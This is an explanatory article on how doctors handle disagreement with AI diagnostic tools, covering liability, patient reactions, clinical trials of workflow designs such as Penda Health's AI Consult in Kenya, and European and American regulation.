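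If the arbiters in the London study had recalled all 2,400 women on whom they overruled the software, some of the 93 who had cancer or later developed it would have benefited. But those 93 would have made up only 4% of the recalls, less than half the 9% at which a biopsy became worthwhile in the earlier example.

The hospital would also lose its independent check on false alarms. If a radiologist confirms every flag because she is afraid to reject one, her confirmation is no evidence that the flag is correct, even though the high rate of agreement in the hospital's records looks reassuring. The check on missed findings should suffer less, because a radiologist runs no comparable risk when she reports something the tool did not flag. Fear of lawsuits therefore leads mostly to more positive findings and more tests.

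Researchers have measured how mock jurors respond and how worried doctors say they are, but how far that worry stops doctors from overriding tools is a prediction. In a survey of members of the Society of Breast Imaging, cited in *Radiologist burnout*, fear of a lawsuit was the third most common source of stress and affected over 52% of respondents. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* found that 132 of 275 respondents in four studies raised concerns about accountability for AI misdiagnosis, but the share ranged from 12% to 85% between studies. The breast-imaging survey was about lawsuits in general, and neither result shows that doctors override tools less often because of such fears.

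The fall in rejected flags at the American health system with the clot detector is consistent with that explanation, but also with learning and automation bias. A more direct test would be to give radiologists the same flagged scans and tell only half of them that the hospital will keep a permanent record of any flag they reject. If the informed group accepted more false flags or asked for more follow-up scans than the other group, the difference would measure the effect of the record.

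### How patients react

Patients may react to a disagreement long before any lawsuit, even if the doctor was right. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (2025), Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. Participants then read results from either a radiologist alone or a radiologist and an AI.

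In one version, the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI did. She measured a nodule at 7 mm, put the risk of cancer at 1% to 2% and advised another scan in six months. The AI measured the same nodule at 9 mm, put the risk at 5% to 15% and recommended more imaging immediately. Another version swapped the two opinions.

| Radiologist's advice | Agreement with it (1 to 6) | Would follow it | Rating of the radiologist (1 to 10) |
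|---|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 4.57 | 63.0% | 7.45 |
| Same as the AI's | 4.55 | 63.3% | 7.55 |
| More testing than the AI advised | 4.63 | 64.5% | 7.58 |
| Less testing than the AI advised | 4.01 | 47.9% | 6.82 |

Patients penalised the radiologist only when she recommended less testing than the AI. As with the jurors, agreeing with the AI did not help her. The penalty was moderate, since the average participant still leaned slightly towards agreeing with her, but more than half would have chosen the immediate test rather than wait as she advised.

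Participants who generally want as much medical care as possible agreed more than others did with the radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI, while those who want as little as possible agreed with her less. These reactions roughly cancelled out in the average. But people who prefer little care did not side more strongly with the radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI. Madanay and colleagues suggest that they may have thought the AI was more accurate, or that the mention of a higher cancer risk may have frightened them.

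Fear of cancer or plain caution could explain the main result without any special trust in AI. A patient who hears one estimate of 1% to 2% and another of 5% to 15% has some reason to want the test now, whether the higher estimate came from an AI or a radiologist. A version of the study with two radiologists who disagreed would have shown whether the AI mattered. The participants were also not typical of people who have lung screening, many of whom are heavy smokers. Nor did the participants know how accurate the AI or the radiologist was.

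Madanay and colleagues expect that clinicians will feel pressure to agree with the AI or recommend more testing than it does, but they did not study clinicians. They also see no easy way to tell patients about a disagreement. Giving patients both recommendations leaves them to choose between the doctor and the AI, while giving them only one hides a disagreement that might matter to them.

### Who should be liable

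The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, wants to reduce doctors' exposure to liability. In an earlier statement quoted by Medical Economics, it asked for limits on liability that fitted "current legal approaches", but it now wants new laws. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* on an AMA framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, which can make a vendor's customers pay its legal costs.

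In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state legislation to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA thinks a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for the harmful errors that result.

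This would help a doctor who accepted a wrong result that she could not check. It would help the radiologist in the mock-jury cases who rejected a correct flag much less, because the AI did not make the mistake. A law that protected doctors who follow a wrong tool, but not those who wrongly overrule a correct one, would give doctors another reason to follow the tool. The disclosure rules might help the radiologist more, since jurors in the bleed case were much more lenient once they knew the AI's error rate.

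Developers can argue that the doctor sees the patient and makes the final decision. That argument succeeded in an Alabama wrongful-death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim reports that the developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

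Companies and hospitals also disagree about who should watch for faults. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance, because a hospital can't easily spot flaws in an opaque system. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the Food and Drug Administration to avoid imposing monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

It matters more to an injured patient that somebody pays than who pays. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, notes that the opacity of AI systems makes it hard to establish what caused an error. A patient may therefore find it harder to prove a case against a developer than against a doctor. If legislators shielded doctors but left licences like the one in Alabama in force, a patient harmed by a faulty tool could have nobody to sue. To prevent this, the law would have to make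 the developer or the hospital liable instead, and compulsory insurance would help ensure they could pay.

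## Ways of arranging the work so that disagreement is useful

A hospital can do little about how juries and patients judge its doctors, but it can decide when a doctor sees a tool's output, what information comes with it and what happens if she disagrees. Researchers have tested changes to each of these steps. Some look promising, but all have drawbacks, usually that they take up somebody's time.

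### Who gives the first opinion

An obvious remedy for anchoring is to have clinicians make their own diagnosis before they see the tool's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour with help from a customised version of GPT-4.

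In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's diagnoses and its suggestions for next steps before writing their own. The other 43 wrote their answers first, using ordinary sources such as Google. They then pasted these into the system along with the case, and could revise them. In both groups, the AI could also make a table listing each diagnosis, who had proposed it, and the evidence for and against it. The table gives the doctor specific points to check, unlike a bare mark on an image.

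| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with ordinary sources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). If the AI was usually right, anything that drew doctors towards its answer would raise their scores, which could explain why this result is the opposite of what concerns about anchoring would suggest. With a less accurate tool, the same influence could lower scores.

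Letting the doctor go first also had an unexpected drawback, because the AI anchored on her answers despite instructions to disregard them while forming its own. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them first and 3% when it had not. An AI that copies a doctor's answers will rarely contradict her, and its agreement is very weak evidence that she is right. Designers could probably prevent this by having the software analyse the case before it receives her answers.

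When doctors went first, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. No group revised its answers without the AI, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look. The doctor-first cases took about a minute longer on average (688 seconds against 631), though that difference could be chance. In 10% of them, the AI failed to produce the comparison table.

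The doctor-first order also leaves a record of what the doctor thought before she saw the output, an advantage the trial did not measure. A hospital needs that record to tell good overrides from bad ones, and mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan unaided first. These benefits are probably worth a minute per case when the tool is often wrong, but when it does better than the doctors who use it, working in this order may mean missing some correct diagnoses.

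### What comes with the advice

A hospital can also leave the order alone and tell the doctor how far to trust each piece of advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), from the team that ran the Pakistani trial of flawed chatbot advice, tested one way to do this. The team gave 72 physicians, all with some training in using AI, six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put serious errors into three of the recommendations. The physicians could choose whether to read the advice.

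Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a coloured light beside each recommendation. According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models from different companies each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's accuracy was 80%, ratings of 90%, 75% and 60% would average 75% and turn the light red.

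Qazi and colleagues reported that physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points. The trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians, but a rough comparison suggests that the cues might offset about half of that drop.

These cues may work less well on real errors. One of the three models that rated the recommendations was GPT-5.1, the model behind ChatGPT-5.1. It could detect an error that the researchers had planted because it had not made that error itself. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the same model will probably give it a high rating, and the other two may do the same. The light would then be green or orange when it should be red. The trial also tested the two cues together, so it cannot show whether the line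 of text about accuracy would have been enough without the coloured light, which requires three extra models to assess every recommendation.

Designers can also choose whether to include explanations with the advice. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study of skin disease by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026. Lay people judged whether moles were cancerous, and clinicians listed possible diagnoses for various skin conditions. The AI gave its prediction and confidence alone, or added similar images, a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, or a plain-language explanation.

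Every kind of explanation made the lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Written explanations raised their confidence even when the AI was wrong, and they often found vague explanations more convincing than specific ones. The clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice, and did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation.

Kempt and colleagues argued that a doctor can meaningfully disagree with a tool only if she can understand how it reached its diagnosis. These results don't refute that, but they suggest that an explanation can persuade people without helping them judge whether it is correct. The comparison between clinicians and lay people is only rough, because the two groups did different tasks. The study also found that people relied on the AI more if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. A reasonable compromise would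 be to show a clinician the prediction after she has made her own diagnosis, and to show the explanation only if the two differ and she asks for it.

### Reminding the doctor who is responsible

Doctors who think the tool shares the blame may check its advice less carefully. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether doctors would be more careful if the software displayed who was responsible. Ninety-six Chinese physicians each worked through ten written cases adapted from the national licensing examination. For each case, they gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating before seeing advice from GPT-5.2, and could change their diagnosis if the advice contradicted it.

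Liu and Wu randomly assigned the physicians to four groups of 24. One group read that the physician was fully responsible for the diagnosis, another that the physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally, and a control group received no such instruction. The fourth group saw reminders about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic" responsibility. In all four groups, the physicians made the final diagnosis in every case.

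The study also measured calibration, or how well the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy. Someone who is 80% confident on average but right in only 70% of cases has a calibration error of 0.10, so lower numbers are better.

| Responsibility | Final diagnosis correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.383 |
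| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Physicians in the dynamic group were right 12.5 percentage points more often than those in the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference. Equal responsibility left them very overconfident. They were also less accurate, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

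The results are encouraging, since the remedy is only a line of text, but they are also a little strange. After seeing the same advice on the same cases, the equal and dynamic groups changed their answers at similar rates, yet their final accuracy differed by 22 points. GPT-5.2 was presumably right about most of these examination questions, so changing an answer to match it should usually have helped both groups. Perhaps the reminders made physicians better at choosing which advice to accept. But Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, and with only 24 in each group, I would want to see the result repeated before any hospital relied on it.

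Liu and Wu point out that alert fatigue could also weaken a reminder's effect over time, and ten cases are too few to show whether it does. A message on a screen also cannot change who is legally liable. A message telling a doctor that she shares responsibility with the software's developers would be false if the developers' licence ruled that out.

### Choosing which disagreements get a second look

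Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, every contradiction would go to a second doctor. Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023), in *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, propose a less demanding version that tries to predict disagreements and sends only a few of them to a second doctor. They studied DrAid, a tool that looks for about 20 findings on chest X-rays, using reports on 9,775 patients at a hospital in Nam Dinh, Vietnam.

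Their design adds a second model that learns from past reports whether the radiologist is likely to agree with the tool about each finding. The prediction determines what she has to do:

| | What the radiologist does |
|---|---|
| Likely disagreement, serious finding | Must answer yes or no before she can file the report |
| Likely disagreement, less serious finding | Sees it in a list and can add it |
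| Likely agreement that the finding is present | Finds it already in the report and can remove it |
| Likely agreement that it is absent | Sees nothing, but can search for it and add it |

If the first radiologist then contradicts the tool about a serious finding, and another model rates the tool's result as trustworthy, the case goes to a second reader. The second reader would get only a neutral question, such as whether the patient has a collapsed lung. He would not know what the tool or the first radiologist said, so he could not simply side with one of them.

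Sanchez and colleagues report an average disagreement rate of 6.5%, although their figures for the individual findings average 5.3%. Both numbers are averages across findings, not the share of X-rays with a disagreement. For 26.6% of X-rays, the tool and the radiologist disagreed about whether the image showed anything at all. The radiologist had seen the tool's findings before finishing her report, so the two would probably have disagreed more often if she had read the X-rays alone.

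The team simulated the model that predicts disagreement instead of building it, to see how accurate it would have to be. They used made-up but plausible weights for how much effort each step takes. If the model caught 80% of disagreements and wrongly predicted disagreement in 3% of the other cases, the radiologist's workload would fall by 4.8%, even with second readings for 5% of disagreements about serious findings. If it wrongly predicted disagreement in 10% of the other cases, her workload would rise by 12%.

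The reason is the same one that makes most sepsis alerts false. Out of 1,000 findings, about 53 would be disagreements at the 5.3% rate, and the model would catch 42 of them:

| False predictions among the other 947 | Disagreements predicted correctly | Disagreements predicted wrongly | Predictions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42 | 9 | 82% |
| 3% | 42 | 28 | 60% |
| 10% | 42 | 95 | 31% |

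Second readings were a smaller expense. Even if every disagreement about a serious finding got one, the estimated workload would rise by only 6.7%.

The main danger is in cases where the system predicts that the radiologist and the tool will agree. The radiologist may be tempted to leave in a finding that is already in the report, and can easily miss one that the system hides. The model also learns from past behaviour rather than patients' true diagnoses, and a single radiologist had read more than 99% of these X-rays. If she and the tool both tend to overlook small fractures, the model will predict agreement and show her nothing.

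Google DeepMind (2023) described a different approach, CoDoC, which learns whether the tool or the clinician is more likely to be right. Training it requires the tool's confidence score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis for each past case. Knowing which is more likely to be right is more useful than knowing whether the two will disagree, but many hospitals would struggle to collect the true diagnoses.

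### Interrupting only for serious concerns

Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, listened to an infant's chest and heard a sign of a heart defect. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, she says that on any other day she would have missed it and sent the child home. She credits AI Consult, a tool that checks her work as she types.

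Penda Health, which runs the clinic, is a network of primary care centres in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years plus a supervised internship and then see patients on their own. The first version of AI Consult gave advice only when the officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the second version, which runs in the background. Whenever an officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o reviews it and returns one of three colours:

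- Green is a tick, meaning no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell that the officer can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before going on, though she can still keep her decision.

Penda worked out several of the details by trial and error. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. An early version had no green tick, so officers waited in case an alert was coming. Early prompts also raised red alerts whenever the patient's history was incomplete, which happened so often that Penda had to settle for less thorough histories.

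From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording alerts without showing them. This let the team compare what officers did when they saw an alert with what they did when it was hidden.

Showing officers the alerts made little difference at first. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then appointed peer coaches, discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and told each officer how she ranked on unresolved alerts. The rate fell to 20% among officers who could see the alerts and stayed around 40% among the rest.

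Physicians reviewed records from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They found that, in the period after coaching began, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The figures work out to a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% of visits with it. During the first month, the reductions had been too small to rule out chance. Pairs of reviewers agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and employed some of the researchers.

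The median visit was 3.4 minutes longer with the tool, which prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Each diagnostic error prevented therefore took about an hour of officers' time, though the tool also prevented some treatment errors in that hour.

The coaching probably explains much of the success, but it also carries a risk. An officer can improve her rank by complying with the software, whether or not it is right. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, so the officer's diagnosis seems to have been acceptable in more than half of them. They also found diagnostic errors in 20% of visits that ended green. By the end of the rollout, at least a tenth of the officers with the tool had no unresolved red alerts, and some of them may have been giving up sound decisions to achieve this.

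### The Kenyan trial

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes followed almost immediately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult from 22 April to 16 July 2025. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* on 26 June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis.

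Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but that difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

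The tool did improve the records. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used it. The title of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from one of the institutions involved, may slightly overstate this result, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, and a better note does not always mean better care.

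The trial also shows how officers handled disagreement when nobody was pushing them to comply. The experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officers' response was justified only 28% of the time. By that standard, under-reliance was a much bigger problem than over-reliance, even though the tool interrupted only for serious concerns and was usually right when it did.

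Several things could have hidden a benefit. The trial began four days after the rollout ended, so some officers in the control group had probably just spent weeks using the tool. During the rollout, officers with the tool had started to trigger fewer red alerts, apparently because they had learned from earlier ones. If they kept those habits, the control group would have done better than officers who had never used the tool. Agweyu and colleagues also note that Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them feedback, which left less room for improvement.

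The tool was at least cheap, at about four US cents per patient, and antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower per patient in the group that used it. The median visit took 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time during the rollout had largely disappeared. Officers may have become quicker at dealing with alerts, or they may have spent less time on them without the coaching.

### What regulators require

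Regulators also address over-reliance, but they mostly leave the choice of workflow to manufacturers and hospitals. Besides protecting the power to override a high-risk system, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the system enable its overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, and remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, so it imposes no rule like Kempt and Nagel's on hospitals. These duties were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to August 2028 at the latest.

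In the United States, the FDA regulates diagnostic software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 act exempts software that advises clinicians if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so do not have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption, so clot detectors and mammography tools need FDA review however well their results are explained. Under the FDA's guidance, software for urgent decisions does not qualify either, because clinicians may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

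The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. The September 2022 version denied the exemption to software that gives a single recommendation, partly because people are more likely to over-rely on one answer than on a list. Under the new version, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The clinician's own review then matters more, because she may no longer see any alternatives. Kenya's device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit.

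Both approaches depend on what the clinician knows. Under European law she should be aware of automation bias, and under American law she should be able to check the reasons for the software's advice. Neither is a strong safeguard on the evidence so far. Flawed advice misled the physicians in the first Pakistani trial even though they had taken a course on AI, and the clinicians in the dermatology study did better without explanations than with them. A rule that required the software to record a clinician's diagnosis before showing its own would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could check the order of the entries.
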